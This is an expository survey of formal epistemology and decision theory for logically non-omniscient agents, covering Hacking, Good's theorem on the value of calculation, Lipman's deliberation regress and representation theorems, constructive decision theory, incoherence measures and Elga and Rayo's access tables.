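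Suppose an agent has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B" but the agent has not noticed this. All eight combinations of truth values are personally possible, and any three degrees of belief are allowed. The agent may be less confident of C than of A. Once it notices that C is "A or B", only four combinations remain. If it believes A to degree 0.3 and B to degree 0.4, its degree of belief in C must now lie between 0.4 and 0.7. If it then learns that A and B cannot both be true, its degree of belief in C must be 0.7.

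This kind of learning needs its own rule for revising beliefs. The usual rule is conditionalisation, by which an agent who learns E replaces P(H) with P(H given E). Conditionalisation requires the agent to already have a degree of belief in E, but the agent above had no opinion about any sentence such as "C means the same as 'A or B'". Pettigrew's rule is to drop the worlds the agent has ruled out and scale up the remaining weights to add up to 1. In his example, the agent's degrees of belief are ¼ in A, ⅔ in B and ¾ in "A or B", which correspond to the weights in the third column.

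| A | B | Weight before | Weight after learning that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2/12 | 0 |
| true | false | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| false | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The new degrees of belief are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". An agent that plans to respond in any other way is open to a set of bets, some made before the discovery and some after, that lose money whatever it discovers.

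In 1983, Daniel Garber applied Hacking's approach to a puzzle that Eells discusses in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein wrote his field equations, and the anomaly seems to support them. But someone who is already certain of the evidence E cannot become more confident of a hypothesis H by conditionalising on E, since P(H given E) equals P(H) when P(E) is 1.

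Garber suggested that the scientist instead learns that H entails E. A logically omniscient scientist would have known this all along, but one of Hacking's agents can be unsure of it. Suppose the scientist gives 0.3 to "H is true and entails E", 0.1 to "H is true but does not entail E", 0.2 to "H is false but entails E" and 0.4 to "H is false and does not entail E". The scientist's degree of belief in H starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist works out that H entails E, it rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

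Pettigrew adds that the scientist must treat the entailment as a separate claim. If learning it only ruled out the worlds where H is true and E is false, the scientist's degrees of belief would not change, because someone certain of E already gives those worlds zero probability.

### What a calculation is worth

In the classical theory, the threat of a Dutch book gives an agent a reason to work out the digit. Hacking's agents do not face that threat from people as ignorant as themselves, so they need another reason to work it out.

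In Hacking's example, a bettor has a problem in binary arithmetic with three candidate answers. The bettor believes two of them to degree 0.4 each, and either wins $2 if correct. The bettor believes the third to degree 0.2, and it wins $4 if correct. Any guess has an expected value of 80 cents, since 0.4 × $2 and 0.2 × $4 are equal. A bettor who calculates first will pick the right answer, and can expect 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40. The calculation is therefore worth $1.60. If each step costs 25 cents, six steps cost $1.50 and seven cost $1.75, so it pays to calculate if the answer takes no more than six steps.

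The general result is Good's theorem, also from 1967. Suppose an agent must choose between some options and can first learn, for free, the answer to a question. Let a be the option it would choose without learning the answer. Whatever the answer turns out to be, a is still available, so the option that then looks best must look at least as good as a. Averaging over the possible answers E gives

Σ P(E) × (highest expected utility given E) ≥ expected utility of a.

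The left side is strictly greater if some answer the agent thinks possible would make it prefer another option to a. Others reached this result before Good. Pettigrew finds the theorem in Savage's 1954 book, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Thinking usually has a cost, so Pettigrew says the agent ought to think if that cost is lower than the expected gain. In the choice between a payoff equal to a binary digit of pi and a sure 0.6, calculating first raises the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent should work out the digit only if this costs less than 0.2. If the sure option paid 1, the calculation would be worth nothing, since no result could make the digit the better choice. Savage had asked for the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, and Hacking and Good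 provide a way to do this for choices like this one.

Doing part of a calculation can also be worthwhile. Suppose one step would tell Hacking's bettor whether the $4 answer is right. With probability 0.2 it is, and the bettor collects $4. If it is wrong, the other two answers are equally likely, and a guess between them is worth $1. The expected value is 0.2 × $4 + 0.8 × $1 = $1.60, which is 80 cents more than betting without the step, and the step costs 25 cents. If the $4 answer turns out to be wrong, finishing the calculation is worth one more dollar, enough to pay for four more steps.

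In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands and examines what the proof assumes. One assumption is that finding out the answer does not itself change what the options will yield. This assumption fails if, for instance, a rival gets a better prize whenever the agent stops to think.

Another assumption, that the agent learns the true answer, is a particular problem for arithmetic because people make mistakes. Suppose Hacking's bettor gets the calculation right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The expected winnings after calculating are 0.95 × $2.40 = $2.28. Paying for six steps reduces this to 78 cents, which is less than a guess is worth. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to uncertain information, provided the agent revises its beliefs by Richard Jeffrey's rule.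 So an unreliable calculation that costs nothing still does no harm on average, but its unreliability reduces the amount worth paying for it.

### How much ignorance the theory excuses

A standard that lets agents be ignorant of logic may seem to excuse those who don't bother to think. Pettigrew calls this the problem of logical sloth, and credits Hacking with seeing that Good's theorem answers it. A lazy agent may be coherent but still irrational, because it skips a calculation whose benefits it should expect to outweigh the effort.

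This answer fits many ordinary judgments. It takes almost no effort to see that "neither A nor B" implies "not A", so there is little excuse for doubting it. A logic teacher who doubts a law after proving it a hundred times has less excuse than a first-year student who would need an hour to prove it. An agent that could do all reasoning instantly and without effort would have no excuse for being ignorant of any logical truth. It could still have an excuse for not knowing the weather, because finding out might take time or effort. On this view, only agents without our limits are required to be logically omniscient.

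However, Good's theorem measures the value of thinking by the agent's own degrees of belief. Suppose another bettor faces the same arithmetic problem, with a prize of $2 for any correct answer, and believes the first answer to degree 0.98 on no basis. Guessing has an expected value of $1.96 and calculating can raise it to at most $2, so paying 25 cents for even a single step looks like a waste. The bettor's groundless confidence is coherent by Hacking's standard, since nothing the bettor knows rules it out, and it also removes the reason to check. The theory gives grounds for criticising people who leave open questions they could easily settle, but much weaker grounds for criticising people who are sure of the wrong answer. Pettigrew's second version of Good's theorem, in which the gain is accuracy instead of money, has the same limitation, since the agent's present beliefs also determine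 how much accuracy it expects to gain.

Dogramaci thinks Hacking's wording allows another excuse. If the axioms apply only to what an agent knows, the agent can escape them by refusing to believe things. Dogramaci's amended rules therefore apply to what the agent is in a position to know. For instance, an agent who is considering a claim and is in a position to know it should believe it to degree 1. An agent is in a position to know a consequence one easy step away, but not a remote one such as Fermat's Last Theorem unless the agent has a proof.

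The rules also apply only to claims that the agent is interested in or ought to be. Dogramaci takes this restriction from Gilbert Harman, who advised against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". Dogramaci uses it to answer a case that David Christensen had used to defend logical omniscience as an ideal. In his example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. She is clearly irrational, and Christensen sees her failure as a small instance of falling short of omniscience. Dogramaci replies that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but may have no reason to care about Fermat's Last Theorem.

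Dogramaci's main addition is a set of rules for reasoning. The axioms specify how degrees of belief should fit together at one time, but not how an agent should reach them. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both, should revise the degrees of belief in each suspect's guilt *because* of that knowledge, until the two add up to 1. Dogramaci expects rules like this to explain the restated axioms.

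Dogramaci is less happy with theories that replace what the agent knows with whatever seems possible to the agent, as J. Robert G. Williams has proposed. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to rain tomorrow, 0.5 to snow and 0.75 to "rain or snow". These numbers are coherent if the person gives 0.25 to both rain and snow, even though they look like a mistake in addition. Dogramaci suspects that one can always find some possibility that makes the numbers coherent, in which case nobody would ever count as irrational under the theory.

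Pettigrew replies that reasoning can rule out a world without producing the degree of belief that should follow. For example, a logic teacher who has proved many times that "if P then Q" implies "if not Q then not P" is irrational if some mental lapse leaves them with a degree of belief of 0.5 in that implication. This shows that an agent can break the rule. But Pettigrew also says that people cannot rule out every world in which a claim is false without realising it, and he needs this to answer the charge that his rule is too demanding. So the agents who break his rule have realised that a claim must be true but are still unsure of it, which is rather unusual. Pettigrew also leaves open which mental processes rule out a world, and until somebody settles that, Dogramaci's suspicion is hard to dismiss.

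### Deciding how long to deliberate

In Hacking's example, the price of each step is fixed and the sums are easy. But an agent who does not know how many steps a calculation will take has to estimate the number, which also takes effort. Deciding first whether the estimate is worth making would take effort too. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes this as a regress of higher-order decision problems, which may be the kind of paradox that Savage suspected.

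Hacking's standard makes the regress less of a problem. An agent can be coherent without having worked out what a calculation is worth, because that value is one more thing it does not know. It can act on its present guess about the value, just as it can bet on a digit it has not computed, and coherence does not require it to settle the value before it starts calculating.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks whether a theorist can describe a bounded agent consistently. If the agent chooses badly because choosing well takes effort, it seems odd to assume that it chooses the best *method* of choosing. Lipman treats thinking as eliminating states that the agent did not realise were impossible, an approach he credits Hacking with discussing first.

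In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a second option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent knows the rule but not what it implies, so it is uncertain about the second payoff. Its third option is to try to compute the answer. It may not know how hard the computation is or whether its calculator can manage it, and it could look for a book of algorithms. Each new option brings further uncertainty, which the agent could also try to reduce in new ways.

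D₀ is the set of original actions. D₁ adds the procedures for choosing among them, D₂ adds the procedures for choosing among those, and so on. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every available way to resolve the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set. The union of all the finite levels is generally not a fixed point. For example, a procedure that performs a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end belongs to no finite level, so the union does not contain it.

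The construction therefore has to continue past all the finite levels, using transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond infinitely many steps. Lipman proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point if there is a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can depend on. Without such a limit, no fixed point can exist, because there would be a separate computation to test for every set of states. There are always more sets of states than states, so the agent would always have more options than the model of its uncertainty could cover.

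The theorist, not the agent, goes through these levels to describe the agent's situation. The agent then picks whatever option looks best to it. Lipman argues that assuming this is harmless, because an agent would hardly choose anything else. If he is right, it is consistent to assume that a limited agent uses the "optimal" procedure, which removes one reason for expecting a paradox.

But "optimal" here means only "best in the agent's opinion". Lipman's theorem shows that a suitable set of options and perceptions exists, but not how to construct that set or how an agent's perceptions arise from a real problem. He says those perceptions may be badly wrong. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) instead starts from the fact that people do stop deliberating at some point, and requires a solution to explain what makes it rational to stop there. In Lipman's model, an agent who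 gives up after one step because arithmetic looks hopeless has chosen optimally, and so has one who spends a year on a ten-dollar bet because success always looks close.

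## Preference axioms for agents who miss logical equivalences

Lipman's model of deliberation takes an agent's perception of its problem as given, even if it is mistaken. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), Lipman tries to derive that perception from the agent's choices. Economists usually define rationality by behaviour in this way. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses like a coherent maximiser of expected utility. If we weaken the axioms so that an agent can satisfy them without knowing all of logic, we can ask what beliefs the weaker axioms imply.

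### Two tickets on the same slip

Someone draws a slip of paper at random from a hat that holds three. Two of the slips read 6,505 and one reads 6,495. One ticket pays a dollar if the slip drawn reads 6,505. Another pays a dollar if the number on the slip is 3,847 + 2,658. The sum is 6,505, so the two tickets always pay the same. But an agent in a hurry may be unsure of this, since anyone who forgets to carry the first 1 will get 6,495.

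Suppose the agent believes to degree ⅔ that the sum is 6,505 and to degree ⅓ that it is 6,495, and values each additional dollar equally. The agent values the ticket with the plain number at ⅔ of a dollar and the ticket with the sum at ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 5/9 of a dollar, so it prefers the ticket with the plain number.

In Savage's framework the two tickets are one act, because they pay the same in every possible state. His first postulate, that the agent ranks all acts, implies that every act is at least as good as itself. An agent who strictly prefers one ticket to the other violates this postulate.

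Lipman gives three reasons not to repair Savage's theory simply by adding states in which the sum is 6,495 and keeping the rest. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called such states "impossible possible worlds". First, Savage's agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, so a bounded agent would have to compare far more acts than an ideal one. Second, the theorist needs some reason for including one absurd state and not another. Third, Savage's axioms require sensible preferences given any information, which would now include contradictions. It is hard to say what someone should prefer on learning that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

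### Lipman's theorem

Lipman keeps the possible states and the ordinary acts, but treats a piece of information as a sentence rather than a set of states, so two logically equivalent sentences can affect the agent differently. The agent has a separate ranking of the acts for each consistent set of sentences it might learn.

Suppose someone tells our agent about the slip before it chooses between the plain-number ticket and a sure 90 cents. If it hears "the slip reads 6,505", it takes the ticket. If it hears "the slip reads 3,847 + 2,658", its degree of belief in 6,505 rises only to (4/9)/(5/9) = 0.8, so it takes the 90 cents. Economists call this a framing effect. No ordinary expected utility representation allows it, because equivalent sentences rule out the same possible states.

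Lipman says that an agent recognises two sets of sentences as equivalent if they are logically equivalent and the agent ranks all acts the same way after learning either. A set I is *more informative* than a set J if the agent recognises I as equivalent to J, or to I and J together. The agent's preferences are *consistent* if they meet two conditions:

- If I is more informative than J, and J than K, then I is more informative than K.
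- I is more informative than J exactly when it is more informative than each sentence in J.

Lipman assumes finitely many possible states and finitely many different rankings. His first main result is that consistency holds if and only if we can add impossible states to the possible ones, where needed, so that two sets of sentences are true in the same states exactly when the agent recognises them as equivalent.

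A further theorem gives conditions for representing an agent's preferences by expected utility on these enlarged states. The preferences must be consistent, and a numerical scale must be able to represent the agent's rankings. These two conditions are also sufficient if the agent's language contains a contradiction. They are also sufficient if, roughly, an agent who recognises that only one state remains cares only about what each act yields in that state, and the utility scale has no top or bottom.

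For the agent with the hat, three states are enough:

| Slip reads 6,505 | Slip reads 3,847 + 2,658 | Plain-number ticket pays | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $1 | 2/3 |
| false | false | $0 | 1/6 |
| false | true | $0 | 1/6 |

The last state is impossible. Hearing "6,505" leaves only the first state, so the ticket is worth a dollar. Hearing the sum leaves the first and last states, so the ticket is worth (2/3)/(2/3 + 1/6) = 80 cents, as it should be.

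However, the table gives the sum a probability of 5/6, while the agent's degree of belief that the slip bears the sum was only 5/9. No other representation of Lipman's kind would match this degree of belief either. Once the agent has heard "6,505", hearing the sum as well does not change how it ranks the acts, so every state in which the slip reads 6,505 must also be one in which it reads the sum. That makes the sum *at least* as probable as 6,505, but the agent thinks it less probable. The theory therefore reproduces the agent's response to information but not its beliefs. This is because Lipman's acts are still functions on the possible states, so the two tickets are the same act and the agent cannot rank one above the other.

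Consistency also excludes some typical bounded agents. An agent with time for only one step of deduction may be able to deduce J from I, and K from J, but not K from I. Lipman acknowledges that this violates the transitivity condition. The theory therefore covers agents who always miss the same implications, but not agents who miss them because they run out of time.

### Options as programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, let the agent rank the two tickets directly. The options the agent ranks are short programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise do nothing". A program consists of basic actions and tests, which are statements about the world. The agent has a *theory*, a set of tests it takes to be true. The theorist starts with the agent's ranking of programs and derives everything else, including the states and the outcomes.

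The main axiom, cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of programs that produce the same actions the same number of times under every combination of test results the agent's theory allows. If the agent finds each program in the first list, except the last, at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then it must find the last program in the second list at least as good as the last in the first. Otherwise it would prefer one list to an equivalent one.

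For agents who can compare all the programs on offer, Blume and colleagues prove that cancellation holds exactly when an expected utility representation exists. The representation has finite sets of states and outcomes, one probability function and one utility function. Each test corresponds to a set of states and each action to a function from states to outcomes, and the agent ranks programs by their expected utility. If the agent cannot compare some programs, a stronger cancellation axiom is equivalent to a representation with a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. The agent then finds one program at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair.

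If our agent's theory contains the statement that the slip reads 6,505 exactly when it reads 3,847 + 2,658, cancellation requires the agent to be indifferent between the tickets. If the theory doesn't contain it, the agent can prefer the ticket on the plain number. Its probabilities can then be 4/9 that both tests are true, 2/9 that only the plain number is right, 1/9 that only the sum is right, and 2/9 that neither is. These match the agent's actual degrees of belief, 2/3 for the plain number and 5/9 for the sum, but its choices do not determine them. Any probabilities that make "only the plain number" more probable than "only the sum" would explain its preference. Blume and colleagues accept that their representations are not unique.

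Blume and colleagues apply their account to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and others, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the figures gave the number of patients out of 100 who survived, 18% preferred radiation. When the same results were given as deaths, 44% did. On this account, some people's theories do not include the equivalence between "90 live" and "10 die". This fits the data, but it is hard to believe that many people would deny the equivalence if asked. The participants may have known it but not thought of it, or the word "die" may have affected them in some other way.

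So far these agents must obey propositional logic, so they cannot prefer a ticket on a claim to a ticket on its double negation. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in an earlier version of *Constructive Decision Theory*, remove this requirement by letting each test on a finite list be true or false independently of the others. A state may then make both a claim and its negation true, and their theorems still hold.

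### Elliott's theorem

Lipman, like Blume and colleagues, keeps the agent's probabilities coherent by representing its mistakes in the states. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott (2017) uses no states and allows the degrees of belief to be incoherent.

The method adapts Ramsey's. The agent ranks outcomes and simple gambles, each of which gives one outcome if a claim P is true and another if it is false. Elliott considers only gambles whose outcomes, in the agent's opinion, imply the conditions for winning them. "I win a dollar on a slip that reads 6,505" is such an outcome. This prevents the condition from changing what the prize is worth. If the gamble G gives o₁ if P is true and o₂ otherwise, and the agent values these outcomes differently, its degree of belief in P is

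(U(G) − U(o₂)) / (U(o₁) − U(o₂)).

Some of the axioms ensure that there are enough gambles to measure utility, including gambles on claims that the agent believes to degree ½. Others constrain the agent more directly:

- Its ranking of these outcomes and gambles is complete and transitive.
- It never prefers a gamble to the better of its two outcomes.
- The fraction above is the same for every pair of unequal prizes staked on P.
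- It is indifferent between outcomes that it believes equivalent, and between gambles with equally good prizes on conditions that it believes equivalent.

Elliott proves that the agent can then be represented as maximising expected utility over these outcomes and gambles. Only one assignment of degrees of belief, each between 0 and 1, allows this, and the utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. The degrees of belief in P and "not P" add up to 1, and claims that the agent believes equivalent get the same degree of belief. The other laws of probability can fail. In one of Elliott's models, for example, the agent believes P to degree 0.75 and "P or Q" to degree 0.25.

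If a dollar has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0, the formula gives the agent a degree of belief of ⅔ for the plain number and 5/9 for the sum. The agent does not believe that the two conditions are equivalent, so it breaks no axiom by preferring one ticket to the other.

As with Savage's theorem, the uniqueness depends on assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, though here only for a limited class of gambles. An observer also has to know which claims the agent believes are equivalent before applying the axioms, and this is itself a fact about the agent's beliefs. Elliott suggests treating a guess about these beliefs as a hypothesis. If the agent is not indifferent between two claims it supposedly thinks are equivalent, the guess is probably wrong. If several guesses remain, the observer can assume that the agent is usually right about what implies what.

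### Whether impossible states can fit any behaviour

A theorist who may add impossible states can explain a great deal, perhaps too much. Lipman notes that his representation would be almost trivial if the possible states could all have probability zero, and he rules that out. But he does not restrict what an act yields in an impossible state, which leaves the theorist a lot of freedom.

Some people would rather bet on red than on green from Ellsberg's urn, but on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". They have not missed any logical equivalence, yet a model with an impossible state, in which the ball is green or blue without being either one, fits both preferences. The model gives red a probability of ⅓, green ⅙, blue ⅙ and the impossible state ⅓, and a bet wins in the impossible state only if it would win on both green and blue. The probability of winning is then ⅓ on red, ⅙ on green,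 ⅔ on "green or blue" and ½ on "red or blue".

Lipman points out that his theorems cover cases in which a perfect logician violates Savage's other axioms. So an impossible state in the representation is not evidence that the agent has made a logical mistake. Blume and colleagues cite a related result by Grabiszewski. If an agent's preferences in a finite problem are complete, transitive and monotonic (roughly, they favour acts with better outcomes), then the states can always be chosen so that the agent maximises expected utility.

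Blume and colleagues reply that choices can still refute their theory, and that this is a cleaner test than the usual experiment, which also assumes that the subject sees the same states as the experimenter. In the hat example, suppose the agent is offered two more tickets, one that pays a dollar *unless* the slip reads 6,505 and one that pays a dollar *unless* it reads 3,847 + 2,658. If one list holds the two plain-number tickets and another holds the two sum tickets, each list pays exactly one dollar whatever the slip reads. Cancellation therefore forbids the agent to prefer the plain-number ticket in both pairs. Our agent passes, since it values the new tickets at ⅓ and 4/9 of a dollar and so prefers the sum ticket this time. Someone who just dislikes sums would choose the plain number in both pairs and fail. That person would also break Elliott's axioms, because the values of a ticket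 on P and a ticket against P must add up to a dollar.

This is a good answer to the charge that the theory fits *any* behaviour, but it depends on how much logic the theory retains, because each logical rule dropped removes a way to refute the theory. Suppose the second pair of tickets instead pays if the slip does not read the number. In the version without propositional logic, the negated claims count as separate tests, and the theory can explain a dislike of sums as an odd set of beliefs.

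Lipman's remedy is to add assumptions about the agent's reasoning. For example, if the agent recognises every implication from a single sentence to another, the only impossible states needed are those built from possible states by taking the sentences they share and combining the results. But this assumption excludes the agent with the hat, who missed an implication of this kind.

Whether any of these agents is rational is a separate question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, not every departure from the axioms of expected utility is a candidate for modelling bounded rationality. Lipman's axioms do not require an agent to spend any time thinking, so an agent that recognises no equivalences between different sets of sentences still has consistent preferences in his sense, even if it could have seen many of those equivalences at a glance.

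Lipman suggests extending the theory to cover the cost of computation by observing how an agent's states change with the options on offer. Our agent might not work out the sum for a dollar but might for a thousand. The impossible state would then disappear at some prize between the two, and the size of that prize would indicate what the addition cost the agent. But this agent violates Elliott's axiom about prizes, even though it may be allocating its effort sensibly. Its degree of belief that the slip bears the sum would be 5/9 when measured with a one-dollar prize and 2/3 when measured with a thousand-dollar prize.

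## How an agent with incoherent or divided beliefs should choose

Elliott's theorem applies only to agents whose degrees of belief in a claim and its negation add up to 1. This excludes an agent who believes to degree 0.6 that a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and to degree 0.6 that it is 0. It is unclear what it would mean for this agent to keep these beliefs and use them to maximise expected utility.

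Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.6 that a digit is 1 and also to degree 0.6 that it is 0, the only other possibility. Someone offers it a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 1. The agent can calculate its expected profit in three ways. It can multiply the prize by its belief in 1 and subtract the price, which gives 0.6 × $1 − $0.50 = 10 cents. It can weight the possible 50-cent gain by its belief in 1 and the possible 50-cent loss by its belief in 0, which gives 0.6 × $0.50 − 0.6 × $0.50 = 0. Or it can infer from its belief in 0 that it has only a 0.4 chance of winning, which gives 0.4 × $1 − $0.50 = −10 cents. A coherent agent gets the same answer each way because its degrees of belief in 0 and 1 add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.2, so the second method counts the 50-cent price as 60 cents.

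In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses Joshua, whose degrees of belief add up to less than 1. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he has a degree of belief of 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. Option F pays him 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while option G loses him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he uses his belief in heads and gives tails the remaining 0.8, the expected value of F is 3.8 and that of G is 4.6. If he uses his belief in tails and gives heads the remaining 0.8, F is worth 3.2 and G only 0.4. His choice between F and G therefore depends on which of the two beliefs he uses.

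Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, point out that descriptions cause similar trouble. If an agent can believe equivalent sentences to different degrees, pressing a piano key with the left ring finger may have one expected utility when described as "use second finger from left" and another when described as "use fourth finger from right". Similarly, what an agent learns by walking out into a sunny, windy day may depend on whether the evidence is described as "sunny and windy" or "windy and sunny". A decision theory for incoherent agents needs a way to choose between such descriptions. Elga and Rayo doubt that there is an obvious principle for doing so, though they do not claim that there is no answer.

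### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed loss

An agent with incoherent beliefs might try to become less incoherent, which requires a way to measure incoherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, start with the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book. Doubling every bet doubles this loss without changing the agent's beliefs, so they divide the loss by a measure of the size of the bets. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio that an opponent can achieve.

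When the agent's beliefs in the two digits are 0.6 and 0.6, the opponent does best by selling it equal tickets on both. If a winning ticket pays a dollar, the agent is certain to lose 20 cents. Dividing this loss by the sum of the two stakes gives a rate of 0.1, dividing by the larger stake gives 0.2, and dividing by $1.20, the total the agent could lose on the tickets taken separately, gives ⅙.

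The choice of divisor affects how agents compare. Suppose one agent would pay $1.01 for a dollar bill and another would pay $2. If the divisor is the amount each could lose, both have a rate of 1, because each is sure to lose that full amount. If the divisor is the face value of the bill, their rates are 0.01 and 1, which seems more sensible.

The choice of divisor also matters when the rate of incoherence is applied to mathematical claims, as Seidenfeld and colleagues propose. With dollar tickets, an opponent who knows the digit can take a total of one dollar from an agent with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6, and the same from one with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by the larger stake therefore gives both agents a rate of 1. If the divisor is the sum of the stakes, the opponent makes only the more profitable bet, which costs the first agent 60 cents and the second 50, so their rates are 0.6 and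 0.5. Only the second measure counts the first agent, who contradicts itself, as more incoherent.

The method also applies to people who never state a probability. Suppose a statistician must decide whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1, and always uses the best test that wrongly rejects 0 only 5% of the time. When the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, preferring the 5% test to the 10% test makes sense only if 0 is at least 72% probable. When the standard deviation is 2, preferring the 5% test to the 1% test makes sense only if 0 is at most 70% probable. Schervish and colleagues combine these two preferences into a Dutch book with a rate of about 0.024, on the scale that gives ⅙ for beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6.

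### Moving closer to coherence

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asks why it is better to be less incoherent if one will never be fully coherent. Building on joint work with Glauber De Bona, she argues that there is always a way of moving towards coherence that reduces guaranteed loss and guarantees greater accuracy.

If the agent with degrees of belief 0.6 and 0.6 lowers both to 0.55, its rate of incoherence falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Its total inaccuracy, measured by de Finetti's squared penalty, also falls from 0.52 to 0.505, whichever digit is correct. This partly answers Demski's worry that moving partway to an ideal can leave an agent worse off. But the calculation treats both digits as possible, which the full classical standard does not allow.

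Konek objects that a lower guaranteed loss does not mean better choices. If Joshua moves from 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, no one can make a Dutch book against him. But a belief in heads above ⅓ leads him to choose F over G, which lowers his expected payoff, given the known chances, from 4.6 to 3.8. With beliefs of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, he would still be slightly incoherent. Yet whichever of the two beliefs he used to choose between any two bets on the coin, he could expect to do at least as well as with 0.5 and 0.5. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, but we would rather act on the forecaster's beliefs.

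Konek would instead measure how far an agent's choices fall short of the best ones available, averaged over the choices it might face. If Joshua picks G and the coin lands heads, he gets −1 when he could have had 3, a shortfall of 4. If it lands tails, G was the best choice and the shortfall is 0. For beliefs about a claim and its negation, Konek proves that some move towards coherence is guaranteed to reduce both the average shortfall and inaccuracy, provided the two measures are similar enough, but leaves open why they should be that similar.

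This measure covers only choices between two options that depend on a single claim. Coherent beliefs determine an expected value for any quantity the agent cares about. Because incoherent beliefs do not, Konek holds that they give no guidance in more complicated decisions.

New evidence can also undo an agent's progress. Babic (2020) objects in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that Bayesian updating may make an incoherent agent either more or less coherent, depending on the data. For example, a juror might believe a defendant guilty to degree 0.6 and innocent to degree 0.5. The juror gives a fingerprint match a probability of 0.5 overall, 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 if not. After a match, Bayes' rule gives 0.6 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.96 for guilt and 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.2 for innocence, so the sum rises from 1.1 to 1.16. Without a match, the same rule gives 0.24 and 0.8, and the sum falls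 to 1.04.

### Obvious steps in a long chain

Elga and Rayo want a theory that permits some but not all ignorance of logic. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note nearby. Surely he may look at it, but on the classical theory he is already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking would be a waste.

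Dropping every requirement of coherence would permit Watson to look, but it would also permit him to believe "it is sunny and windy" more strongly than "it is sunny". We would like to require him to respect obvious entailments, and only those, where respecting an entailment from A to B means believing B at least as strongly as A.

Elga and Rayo show that no such requirement is possible for a single set of degrees of belief. Take a proof in which each line follows obviously from the one before, and write q(A₁), q(A₂) and so on for the agent's degrees of belief in the lines. If the agent respects every step, then

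q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). The agent must therefore also respect the entailment from the first line to the last, however hard it is to see.

One could require only that agents believe each line of a proof almost as strongly as the line before it. An agent might then believe the first line to degree 0.9 and the last line, a hundred steps later, to degree 0.3, losing 0.006 at each step. On tickets that pay a dollar, a bookmaker who saw only one step could make less than a cent from this agent, while one who saw the whole proof could make 60 cents. But this requirement would also allow someone to believe "it is sunny and windy" 0.006 more strongly than "it is sunny", which is plainly a mistake.

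### A table of beliefs for different situations

Elga and Rayo respond by giving the agent more than one set of degrees of belief. They build on David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's idea that a person may have access to a piece of information for some purposes but not others. Suppose two people are trying to complete the English word "_ _ _ _ M T". Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. Yet one fills in the blanks at once and the other is stuck.

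An *access table* represents this divided mind. Each row pairs a type of choice situation with a probability function, which gives the agent's degrees of belief in that situation. Each function is coherent, but different rows may assign different probabilities to the same proposition. In the stuck solver's table, the correct spelling of "dreamt" has a high probability in the row for situations where the word has come up, and a low probability in the row for situations where it hasn't.

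The choice rule is to maximise expected utility using the probability function for the agent's current situation. If the table has only one row, this is the classical rule.

The beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6 might come from a table like this:

| Situation | Belief that the digit is 1 | Belief that the digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks whether the digit is 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Someone asks whether the digit is 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

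The 50-cent ticket on 1 is now worth 10 cents more than its price in the first situation and 10 cents less in the second. In each situation, every method of calculating gives the same answer because the beliefs in that row add up to 1. The piano-key problem also disappears, because a row assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and equivalent descriptions refer to the same set.

The agent is still open to the original Dutch book. A bookmaker can ask about 1 on Monday and sell the agent a ticket on 1 for 60 cents, then ask about 0 on Tuesday and sell it a ticket on 0 for the same price. Each purchase satisfies the choice rule. If the bookmaker offered both tickets together, the agent would be in a third situation, with a separate set of coherent beliefs, and would not pay $1.20 for the pair.

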